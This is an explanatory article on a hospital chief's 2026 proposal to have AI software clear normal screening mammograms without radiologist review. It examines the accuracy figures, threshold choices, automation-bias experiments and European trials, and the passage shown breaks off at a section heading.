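# Mitchell Katz's claim that AI could replace many radiologists

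## What Katz proposed and how mammograms are read now

Mitchell Katz is the president and chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system and the largest such system in the United States. On 25 March 2026 he said at a panel that artificial intelligence could already replace many radiologists, the doctors who specialise in examining X-rays and other medical images. His main example was the screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, taken to find cancer early. He proposed that software read each mammogram first and that a radiologist look only at those it marked as abnormal. Federal law currently requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. Radiologists and a union of the hospital system's own doctors objected loudly, though most of them argued about replacing radiologists in general. Few discussed whether a woman can safely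 receive a normal result that no doctor has checked, as she would under Katz's proposal.

### The panel of 25 March

Crain's New York Business, a local business newspaper, hosted the discussion and published an account of it. Much of the later coverage relies on a trade-press retelling, Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. It quotes Katz's main claim, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", and his condition that hospitals would have to take on what he called the "regulatory challenge".

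Katz is a doctor but not a radiologist. He trained in internal medicine and still practises primary care on the Lower East Side of Manhattan, according to the City of New York's *Mayor-Elect Mamdani Renominates NYC Health + Hospitals President & CEO* (2025). He previously ran the health departments of San Francisco and Los Angeles County, and the city credits him with eliminating the deficit in Los Angeles. New York appointed him in 2017. According to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, the system he runs has 11 hospitals, five nursing facilities, dozens of community health centres, more than 40,000 staff and its own insurance plan, and treats over a million New Yorkers a year. Many of those patients are uninsured or rely on public insurance, which limits what the system can earn from a scan.

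Radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown. Katz proposed letting AI do the first reading of screening mammograms, with radiologists double-checking whatever the software found abnormal. He expected this to bring "major savings" and allow more women to be screened. He asked the other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New York State to change its regulations so that AI could read images "without a radiologist", but he announced no plan. In the reported remarks, he did not name a product or a start date, or say how confident the software would have to be before a scan could go unread by a radiologist.

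Katz's claim about "a great deal of radiologists" is much broader than the arrangement he described. Radiologists also read CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, and X-rays of chests and bones, and many of them perform procedures such as biopsies. Screening mammography is unusual because the views are standard, the question is nearly always whether there is a sign of cancer, and the great majority of the women have nothing wrong. A hospital could use software to read every normal screening mammogram and still need radiologists for everything else, so even complete success in breast screening would not make the broad claim true.

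It is hard to tell from the coverage how far Katz's proposal extends. Radiology Business attributes the savings to breast screening but describes the request to the state as covering "images" in general. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* also includes savings from first readings of other X-rays. Katz seems to have described a procedure only for breast screening, so that is the part of his proposal that can be compared with evidence.

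David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, made the strongest claim about accuracy. He said his network already uses AI on mammograms and that it is "actually better than human beings". For women who are not at high risk, he said, a negative result is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000". That is the error rate among normal results, which differs from the share of cancers found. Since the law still requires a doctor to interpret each mammogram, Westchester's software presumably works beside radiologists, so its results would be weak evidence of how well software performs alone.

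Sandra Scott, chief executive of One Brooklyn Health, agreed with Katz. Her small safety-net system treats many patients who are uninsured or on public insurance, and its margins are tight. "It would be a game-changer," she said. Her reported remarks were about her institution's position and did not address accuracy.

Some of the coverage confused who had said what. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributed the phrase "better than human beings" to Katz. TechSpot put quotation marks around a sentence about missed cancers that was mostly Radiology Business' paraphrase of Lubarsky. This matters for judging Katz because, in the fuller account, he argued mainly from cost and access, while Lubarsky claimed that software outperforms doctors.

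### The first replies

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist with North Coast Imaging in San Diego, gave Radiology Business the most quoted response. He said any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He called hospital administrators "easily duped by AI companies" and said hospitals were happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it was legal.

"AI-only" fairly describes the part of Katz's scheme in which software reports a scan as normal and no radiologist reads it, so Suhail's warning applies to that part. As reported, though, the warning did not include an estimate of how many cancers the software would miss. Radiologists miss cancers too, so whether the scheme would harm patients depends on how the software's misses compare with theirs. A prediction of deaths without that comparison cannot settle the question.

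Joe Wilkins repeated the warning in *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He took Katz to mean vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that accept pictures as well as text. He added that Stanford researchers had found such models could score well on a chest X-ray test without receiving any images, and would then write fluent explanations of findings in the missing images. This is a serious defect in a chatbot used to read X-rays, but it has very little bearing on most mammogram software, which is trained on large numbers of mammograms to mark suspicious spots and produce a score.

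Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents physicians in Katz's hospitals and clinics, responded on 6 April with a statement by its president, Frances Quee. She urged the leadership to "value healers over algorithms" and welcomed technology that would "strengthen, not replace" physicians' judgement. Her statement concerned replacement in general and did not mention mammograms. A union has an interest in its members' jobs and a hospital chief has one in his wage bill, so neither side's position is good evidence of what the software can do.

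Quee also promised to seek clarification from Katz. The Doctors Council news list showed no follow-up as of 5 June, and a search up to December 2026 found no later clarification from Katz, the hospital system or the city. One may still exist, because Katz reports regularly at the system's public meetings, as in his *Queens Annual Public Meeting* report (2026), and the press could easily have missed a few sentences there.

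The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging interviewed three radiologists, and their answers were calmer. Hall (2026), in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, reported them on 15 April:

- Nicholas Galante, who directs informatics at Radiology Associates of North Texas, expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and leave them more time for hard cases and for talking to patients.
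- Andrew Del Gaizo warned about hype and about unsettled questions of regulation and legal liability, and thought the radiologist's role would change. He is chief medical information officer of Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has a commercial interest in AI that assists them.
- Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compared radiology to flying. Aircraft can fly almost by themselves, yet airlines keep two pilots, and Succi would still choose the plane with the pilots even knowing the data.

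None of the three, as quoted, discussed breast screening. Succi's comparison comes closest, as an argument for a human backup on every flight, however good the machine. Applied to Katz's scheme, it would rule out letting AI clear any mammogram on its own. But, as Succi openly acknowledged, it is more a preference about risk than a finding. He also said that AI makes "critical errors", but the study of his that the article mentions tested large language models on diagnostic reasoning, again a different technology from mammogram software.

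*Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a commentary on AuntMinnie, another radiology news site, does acknowledge that hospital leaders cite better performance in screening mammography, but it argues broadly that AI cannot replace radiologists "in any meaningful or scalable way". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, replied mainly about money. Within three weeks, many radiologists had responded to Katz, but they had hardly examined the specific arrangement he described. Examining it requires some knowledge of how mammograms are read now.

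### From the X-ray machine to the letter

A technologist presses each breast between two plates and takes one X-ray from above and one at an angle, so the usual examination produces four images. Many American clinics now use 3D mammography, also called digital breast tomosynthesis, in which the X-ray tube sweeps through an arc and a computer builds a stack of thin slices from the exposures. The slices help to separate a tumour from normal tissue lying over it, but they also give the radiologist many more images to read.

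The woman usually goes home before anyone has read the scan. The images go to an archive, and a radiologist opens them later, often in a long batch. The radiologist compares them with any earlier mammograms, since a small change over two years can mean more than anything in a single image. She looks for masses, clusters of tiny calcium specks, tissue that seems pulled out of shape and differences between the two breasts. Her decision is close to yes-or-no: either the scan is normal (or shows something plainly harmless), or the woman should come back.

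In a recall, a clinic calls a woman back for more tests after a screening mammogram. She usually has more X-rays of the suspicious spot, often an ultrasound, and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, but the recall still causes them days or weeks of worry and takes up clinic appointments and staff time.

Finally, the clinic sends a report to the woman's doctor, if she has one, and a letter in plain language to the woman. American clinics have 30 days to send that letter, and less time if the result strongly suggests cancer. The letter tells about nine in ten women that their mammogram is normal and invites them to return in a year or two. Katz's scheme would leave the X-ray procedure and the letter much as they are, but no doctor would have judged the scans that AI cleared.

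The size of this change depends on how many people read each mammogram today. The United States usually uses single reading, in which one radiologist reads each mammogram and makes the final decision. Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, often without knowing each other's opinion. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a joint discussion settles the case. The second reader finds some cancers that the first missed, and the discussion prevents some unnecessary recalls.

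For 10,000 women, double reading takes 20,000 readings plus the discussions, and single reading takes 10,000. A European programme can give one of the two readings to software, save nearly half of the radiologists' work, and still have a doctor look at every woman's scan. An American clinic has only one radiologist read each scan. Software can speed up that reading, but the clinic can reduce the number of readings only if no doctor reads some of the scans. Katz's proposal therefore conflicted with the law, and a European result about replacing the second reader would not by itself answer his question.

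### How to tell whether screening works

Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 of them have breast cancer. The numbers in the table are invented but close to the results of single reading in American practice.

| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist recalls | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Radiologist reports normal | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |
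| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a test flags, here 50 out of 60, or 83 percent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 8,990 out of 9,940, or about 90 percent. Raising one tends to lower the other. A radiologist who recalled everybody would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero, so a claim that some reader is "better" needs both figures, or one of them with the other held fixed.

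The recall rate in the example is 10 percent. European programmes generally recall fewer women, often under 5 percent. The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, is 5. Researchers like the detection rate because it is available within weeks, once the biopsies are done. But it depends on how much cancer there was to find, so a clinic with older patients will have a higher rate even if its radiologists are no more skilled. A higher rate is also not always better, because some of the additional cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused the woman problems.

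The ten missed women are harder to count because their cancers are discovered only later, when a lump appears or another test reveals the disease. A cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers are not always the reader's mistake. Some are visible on the old mammogram when a radiologist looks again, but others were hidden in dense tissue or grew so fast that there was nothing to see at the time. Interval cancers are on average more dangerous than cancers found by screening, so a fall in interval cancers is more convincing evidence of benefit than a rise in detection.

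This delay also applies to sensitivity, because the 60 in the example is known only after the interval cancers have appeared. Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait. American statistics usually include cancers that appear within one year of the scan, while many European programmes invite women every two years and count cancers over the whole interval. The longer count catches more interval cancers and gives a lower sensitivity for the same quality of reading, so comparing American and European figures directly can be misleading.

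These measures allow a rough test of Katz's arrangement. Suppose software flags 3,000 of the 10,000 scans, including 55 of the 60 cancers, and clears the other 7,000. The radiologist then reads 70 percent fewer scans. Some of the 950 women who would have been recalled unnecessarily are spared, because a recall now requires both the software and the radiologist to judge the scan suspicious. But five women with cancer are told their scans are normal. Because the radiologist sees only flagged scans, she can correct the software's false alarms but not its missed cancers, so the scheme can find at most 55 of the cancers, however good she is.

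Those five women are worse off than today only if the radiologist would have caught their cancers, which can't be determined from the software's sensitivity alone. Working alone, she would have missed ten. If the five cleared cancers are all among those ten, she still finds 50. If she would have caught all five, she finds 45, and five women are diagnosed later. The flags might also help her notice a few of the cancers she would otherwise have missed, which would raise the number again. The outcome therefore depends on how many of the cancers the software misses the radiologist would also miss, and on where the software's operators set the score that separates a cleared scan from a flagged one.

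## How software clears a mammogram as normal

The software in Katz's proposal would give each scan a score, and the hospital would clear every scan that scored below a threshold it had set in advance. The hard parts are producing scores that rank scans well by likelihood of cancer and choosing a threshold the hospital could defend, given the cancers it would miss.

### From the images to a score

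The software starts with the same images a radiologist would open, usually four. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a product from the Berlin company Vara on archived examinations from Norway's national screening programme. The software could process only examinations with exactly four images. In a clinic using that version, a radiologist would have to read the mammogram of any woman whose technologist had taken an extra view, whatever her risk.

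Some products also use the woman's earlier mammograms. MammoScreen, which Mayo Clinic has licensed, compares suspicious spots with previous images, according to Radiology Business' *Big-name healthcare orgs tap AI to improve breast imaging workflows*. Radiologists rely heavily on that comparison, but it may help software less. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a test of one commercial model on 30,724 Norwegian 3D mammograms. Adding earlier scans did not significantly improve the model's ability to separate cancers from normal scans.

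The score comes from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. The input is the brightness of every point in the images, and the output is a single number, often between 0 and 1. Engineers train the network on a large archive of old mammograms with known outcomes, rather than writing rules for what a tumour looks like. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. For each scan, a program computes the score and a penalty for error. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true outcome, so a cancer scored at 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1 and a cancer scored at 0.1 gets about 2.3. The program then works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the penalty, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this over the whole archive many times. Finally, the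 engineers test the network on scans that were not used in training, preferably from other hospitals.

These archives are large. According to Health Data Management's *AI, radiologists each bring capabilities to better diagnose breast cancer*, researchers at New York University linked 229,426 screening examinations, with about a million images, to biopsy results. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2024) describes a network designed specifically to remove normal scans from the radiologist's list. The team used 123,248 flat mammograms, of which 6,161 contained cancer, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep learning tool may reduce false-positives in screening mammography*.

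Five percent of the training cases have cancer, compared with less than 1 percent at an ordinary screening clinic. The extra cancers help because a network trained on very few can keep its penalty low by scoring everything as normal. But with the extra cancers, the raw score may no longer be a probability, so a score of 0.05 need not mean a 5 percent chance of cancer. A hospital should use the score only to rank scans unless someone has checked it against local outcomes.

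The labels can also be wrong. A biopsy confirms each "cancer" label, but "normal" usually means only that no doctor diagnosed cancer during some period after the scan. If every radiologist missed a tumour and it was diagnosed only after that period, the scan is labelled normal, and training rewards the network for repeating the mistake. Developers can reduce this problem with longer follow-up and by including interval cancers among the positive examples.

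### Choosing the threshold

A standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For Vara's software, Hovda and colleagues found an AUC of 0.974 when they counted only the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had caught at screening, and 0.921 when they added interval cancers. These figures are good, but some cancers still score lower than many normal scans, so any threshold that clears a large share of the scans will also clear some cancers. The AUC also varied with the X-ray equipment, from 0.927 on Siemens machines to 0.895 on GE machines, so a threshold that works in one clinic may work less well in another.

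The simplest way to set a threshold is by workload. Vara's software gives each scan two scores, one for picking out normal scans and one for picking out probable cancers. A programme can choose to clear, for example, the 70 percent of scans with the lowest scores on the first. Scans marked as neither normal nor probable cancer stay "unclassified" and go to radiologists. Setting the threshold by workload makes staffing easy to predict, but the programme only finds out afterwards how many cancers were missed.

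Changing the threshold greatly affects how many scans the software flags and how many cancers it catches. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a product named Transpara to sort 26,693 flat mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. According to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025), flagging only the elevated group caught 74.4 percent of cancers and flagged 14.0 percent of scans. Flagging the intermediate group as well caught 94.0 percent of cancers but flagged 41.8 percent of scans. The radiologists had caught 88.6 percent of cancers while recalling 7.2 percent.

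Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared two more principled choices in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They used Mirai, a freely available network that estimates a woman's risk of cancer, to score 114,229 mammograms from a San Francisco hospital system. They then simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the low-scoring ones. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within a year of the mammogram in 864 cases.

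One choice was Youden's J, a formula that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the software cleared 75 percent of the scans, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers in real life, so clearing the scans would have lost the other 141, about a fifth of all the cancers they had found. Youden's J is poorly suited to this task because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity (here about 9 cancers) the same weight as one point of specificity (about 1,130 healthy women). Using it means accepting one more missed cancer to save roughly 130 readings. A hospital might conceivably accept that trade-off, but it should at least know that the formula determines it.

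The other option was to find the threshold at which software and radiologists together would miss no more cancers than radiologists alone. At that threshold, the software cleared 36 percent of the scans. Those included 49 cancers, of which radiologists had originally caught 30. To make up for those 30, radiologists would have to find some of the 129 cancers that they had originally missed and that the software now flagged. If they found 30 percent of them, that would be 39, and the scheme would break even or do slightly better. If they found 10 percent, it would come out about 17 cancers behind. Bernstein and colleagues say that the 30 percent is hypothetical. They also used a single site and a network that accepts only flat images, so a commercial product trained to detect tumours might do considerably better. The method can be applied to any product, though, and it rightly measures how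 many more cancers would be missed than under current care.

### Four jobs for the software

A hospital can use this technology in two ways and still have a radiologist read every scan. The older use, dating from the early 2000s, is to mark suspicious spots for the radiologist to examine. Vara admits in its own account of the field that those early systems produced too many false alarms. Most current products also give a suspicion score to a marked spot or to the whole scan.

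Software can also sort the worklist, putting the most suspicious scans at the top. DeepHealth, which sells mammography software, reported ranking 519,281 American mammograms this way and dividing them into four bands. The lowest band held about a quarter of the scans, and radiologists found 0.19 cancers per 1,000 in it. In the highest band, about 5 percent of the scans, they found 72.38 per 1,000, or roughly three quarters of all the cancers they detected. A clinic with that list would still have to read every scan, but it could read the top band before the women left the building and the bottom band at the end of the week.

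Software removes a radiologist's reading only when it clears scans on its own. Vara has obtained European certification for this job, but the other three jobs account for nearly everything that hospitals do with mammogram software today. People in the field use "triage" both for sorting a list of scans and for taking scans off it, so a hospital chief who says that AI already triages mammograms could mean either.

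### Wrong 3 times in 10,000

Lubarsky's figure for Westchester's software is 3 wrong in every 10,000 normal results. That corresponds to a negative predictive value (the share of normal results that are correct) of 99.97 percent.

Nearly any method has a high negative predictive value in screening, because cancer is rare. Suppose 10,000 women come for a mammogram and 70 of them have cancer, which is close to the American rate. A clinic that cleared every woman without looking at the images would be wrong 70 times, for a negative predictive value of 99.3 percent. The value also depends on the mix of patients. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, that had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a negative predictive value of only 94.6 percent. In an ordinary screening population, that would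 be worse than clearing everyone, so the test cases presumably included far more cancers than a clinic would see.

Lubarsky's rate is clearly much better than 70 in 10,000, but how much better depends first on how many scans the software clears. If it clears 6,400 of the 10,000, at his rate it misses about 2 of the 70 cancers and leaves radiologists 3,600 scans to read. If it clears 9,000, it misses about 3 and leaves only 1,000. In that second case, it would flag about 96 percent of cancers while flagging about as many scans as American radiologists recall, and "better than human beings" would be a fair description. But software that cleared only the 1,000 easiest scans could have the same error rate and would save very little work. Lubarsky, as reported, did not say what share of scans the software clears.

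The table compares his figure with published data. The rates are cancers per 10,000 normal results, calculated from the counts or rates in each study.

| Who or what called the scan normal | Share of scans called normal | Which cancers count | Wrong per 10,000 normal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westchester, as Lubarsky described it | not given | not given | 3 |
| Mirai (Bernstein and colleagues) | 10% | diagnosed within 12 months | 3 |
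| Mirai | 36% | diagnosed within 12 months | 12 |
| Mirai | 75% | diagnosed within 12 months | 26 |
| Mirai | 91% | diagnosed within 12 months | 39 |
| Radiologists, same women as Mirai | 91% | diagnosed within 12 months | 14 |
| Vara (Hovda and colleagues) | 70% | found at that screening | 1.5 |
| Vara | 70% | found at that screening or within 24 months | 10 |
| Vara | 90% | found at that screening | 5 |
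| Vara | 90% | found at that screening or within 24 months | 17 |

Mirai reaches Lubarsky's figure when it clears a tenth of the scans. When it clears as many as the radiologists did, its error rate is almost three times theirs. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists, who sometimes also had 3D images, and whose misses count only if the cancer was found within the year. Still, the same network can look excellent or poor depending on its threshold.

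The Norwegian rows show the effect of follow-up. With 70 percent of scans cleared, Vara's software missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.5 per 10,000 cleared scans, which is half of Lubarsky's rate. When Hovda and colleagues added the interval cancers of the next two years, the number among the cleared scans rose to 732, with the same software and threshold. Two radiologists had also passed the scans of the extra 625, and some of the tumours were probably invisible, so the software can't fairly be blamed for all of them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists looking back at 119 interval cancers in Switzerland saw no sign of cancer in 69 percent. But a negative predictive value that leaves out interval cancers measures only agreement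 with the radiologists who read the scans, so it can't show that software is better than they are.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) provides the best American benchmark, based on 458,175 3D mammograms in ordinary practice. Over a year of follow-up, radiologists caught 87.4 percent of cancers and missed 0.8 per 1,000 examinations. They called about 92 percent of the scans normal, so roughly 9 of every 10,000 normal results were wrong. The National Cancer Institute estimates that mammograms miss about 20 percent of cancers, a figure Fortune (2024) repeated. In Norway, with two readers and two years of follow-up, the share was 23 percent. Radiologists also vary. In newer figures from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, 94.3 percent of them were within the acceptable range for sensitivity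 on 3D mammograms.

Westchester's software was wrong 3 times in 10,000 against a benchmark of 9 for human readers, but much of that apparent advantage could come from the choice of women. Lubarsky restricted his claim to women who "aren't considered high risk", while the benchmark covers everyone. Using the consortium's score for a woman's risk over the next five years, Onega and colleagues recorded 31 cancers per 10,000 examinations in the lowest risk group and 136 in the highest. On the simplifying assumption that radiologists miss about an eighth of cancers in every group, they would miss about 4 per 10,000 examinations in the lowest group. If only women with a five-year risk of 2.5 percent or more are excluded, they would miss about 6.

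High-risk women can also push up the count of missed cancers because doctors look harder for cancer in them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* concerns women who had had breast surgery or had the tiny clips that doctors leave at a biopsy site. It lists 18 cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammogram, 8 of which the software had rated as low risk. Half of the 18 were found only because the women were having extra MRI scans. Leaving such women out will lower any reader's error rate.

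Radiology Business names neither the product nor the data behind Lubarsky's figure, and a few searches elsewhere found neither. It is also unclear whether "the test" meant the software alone, since a negative result at Westchester may come from the software and a radiologist together. The figure isn't absurd, because Mirai, Vara and DeepHealth each have a rate of 2 or 3 cancers per 10,000 scans cleared as normal under some conditions. But those conditions range from clearing a tenth of the scans to leaving interval cancers out of the count. Without knowing which conditions resemble Westchester's, nobody can use the number to judge Katz's scheme.

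Negative predictive value is generally a bad headline number because it can make very different thresholds look nearly equivalent. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports that in the Los Angeles study, the value for flat mammograms was 99.8 percent at the threshold that missed a quarter of the cancers and 99.9 percent at the one that missed 6 percent.

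### The radiologist who reads only flagged scans

Experiments suggest that a radiologist reads a scan differently when software has flagged it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and give too little weight to evidence against it. It could lead her to recall too many women because the software flagged their scans, a risk that worried the Los Angeles researchers. It could also lead her to examine the spot that the software marked, find it harmless, and pay less attention to the rest of the breast.

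In the most relevant experiment, published in *Radiology* in July 2026 as *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the British screening programme to read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms again with marks from Lunit, a commercial product. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the software got wrong. It failed to mark 14 of the cancers and put marks on 14 normal scans.

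For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, so a typical reader found 5 or 6 of them instead of 10. The eye-tracking data fit that result, since readers fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47). On normal scans with false marks, however, specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan on which six of the ten readers marked a nonexistent cancer when working alone, but only two did with AI. The software gave its marks on that scan low scores, which may have reassured the readers.

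The experiment was small. The researchers acknowledged that they had used one vendor's product and that the readers had little experience of working with AI (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The readers also all read without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the marks from that of a second reading, although remembering a case would more likely have helped than hurt.

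Under Katz's scheme, if a cancer did not raise the software's score, the software would clear the scan and no radiologist would see it. The software could mislead a radiologist only at the second step, by flagging a scan for the wrong reason. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers after 3D screening. The software marked the true site in 16 of them and some other site in 11. A clinic would have sent those 11 women's scans to a radiologist whose attention was already directed to the wrong place.

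The Nottingham result also weakens a common defence of present practice. When a radiologist reads every scan with AI, she checks the scans it leaves unmarked, but less well than she would unaided. The loss from clearing those scans is therefore smaller than a comparison with unaided reading implies, but it isn't zero. The readers still found 39 percent of the cancers that the software had missed, and they would have found none of those that fell below the threshold if the software had cleared those scans.

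Other experiments found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms while researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the software's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1 percent of the altered cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of scans rated correctly dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers. *Stuck on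 Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports the smallest effect of the three, in an experiment where 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of 7 percent.

None of these rates would apply in a clinic, because real software gives bad advice far less often than 30 percent of the time, and half of the Milan scans showed cancer. When errors are rare, the bias could do less harm overall, but each error could also be harder to catch, since a radiologist who has seen the software be right for months has little reason to doubt it.

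Hospitals can reduce how often people follow the software's wrong advice. In Milan, adding heatmaps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the software cut that rate from 36.1 to 17.8 percent. The researchers also suggested that radiologists record their own opinion before seeing the software's. Under Katz's scheme, radiologists could do this before seeing the marks and scores on a flagged scan, but they would still know that the software had flagged it, because only flagged scans would reach them.

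A higher proportion of the scans on her list would also show cancer. In the San Francisco simulation, 0.76 percent of all the women had cancer, compared with 2.2 percent of those whose scans remained after Mirai cleared three quarters of them. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, and Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which readers called more images abnormal when more of the cases had disease. The radiologist might well find cancers she would have missed among many normal scans. She might also recall more healthy women from this list, which would reduce the savings from the recalls that clearing prevents.

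How many scans a hospital could clear without leaving women worse off depends on whether the gain is 10 percent of the previously missed cancers or 70 percent. With Mirai, the break-even point was about 36 percent of scans for a 30 percent gain and about 53 percent for a 70 percent gain. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the gain directly by having radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and then read the flagged ones at several thresholds.

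## Trials in which AI took over part of the reading

Bernstein and colleagues worked from an archive, and they want hospitals to test clearing on patients as they arrive before anyone relies on it. Three large European studies have partly done so, and they differ mainly in how they handled scans that the software scored as low risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), reports the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which counted those scans as normal without asking a radiologist. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read them instead of two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of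 AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, described Germany's PRAIM study, in which two radiologists still read every scan but could choose to see which ones the software had tagged as normal.

In none of the three did a woman's result depend on software alone.

| | AITIC | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 31,301 | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Who read the low-scoring scans | nobody under the AI method, but two radiologists under the method it was compared with | one radiologist | two radiologists |
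| Compared with | two readers without AI, same women | two readers without AI, other women chosen at random | two readers without AI, on scans the radiologists chose |
| Fall in number of readings | 63.6% | 44% | none |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 against 6.3 | 6.4 against 5.0 | 6.7 against 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Recall rate | 5.5% against 4.8% | 2.2% against 2.0% (interim) | 3.7% against 3.8% (adjusted) |
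| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | the design can't give them | 1.55 against 1.76 | not in the 2025 results |

### AITIC: clearing scans in Córdoba

AITIC comes closest to Katz's proposal. Between March 2022 and January 2024, women aged 50 to 71 joined the trial when they came for their routine two-yearly mammogram. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the procedure in detail. Transpara, which the Los Angeles researchers also tested, scored each scan from 1 to 10. The software cleared scans that scored 7 or less, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

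Every scan also went through the clinic's standard double reading without AI. In this paired design, the researchers applied both methods to the same women, so a difference in results can't come from one group being older or less healthy than the other. The design also protected the women, because if the software cleared a scan with a visible tumour, the two radiologists doing the standard reading could still recall the woman.

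Under the standard method, radiologists found 198 cancers in 62,602 readings. Under the AI method, the software cleared 19,917 scans, and radiologists found 228 cancers in the remaining 11,384 with 22,768 readings. Detection rose by 15.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 6.6 to 24.4 percent. Keeping one radiologist on every scan could have saved at most half of the readings.

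Recall also rose, and by more than the trial's noninferiority standard allowed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative rise of no more than 5 percent, but they measured 14.8 percent, with a confidence interval from 9.0 to 20.6. Allegretto wrongly reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall had met the standard. The published rates imply about 1,720 recalls with the AI method instead of 1,500. About 30 of the 220 additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, which is about the same yield as in the standard method, and the other 190 or so found no cancer.

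The extra recalls came from scans that radiologists read with AI support, not from scans that AI cleared, because no woman is recalled over a scan that nobody reads. Local rules probably added to the rise. Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader asks for it, with no discussion when the two disagree, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study from the same programme. Discussing those disagreements might have prevented some of the unnecessary recalls.

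The overall figures also combine very different results for flat and 3D mammograms. Among the 17,333 women who had flat mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. The rise in detection amounts to roughly 28 more cancers, nearly all of the trial's net gain of 30. Among the 13,968 women who had 3D mammograms, detection and recall both stayed about level while the workload fell by 65.5 percent. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* described the results as consistent across the two techniques, but only the saved work was. A clinic with 3D machines can conclude from AITIC that clearing saved a great deal of reading, but it has no reason to expect the rise in detection that made the headlines.

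### The cancers among the cleared scans

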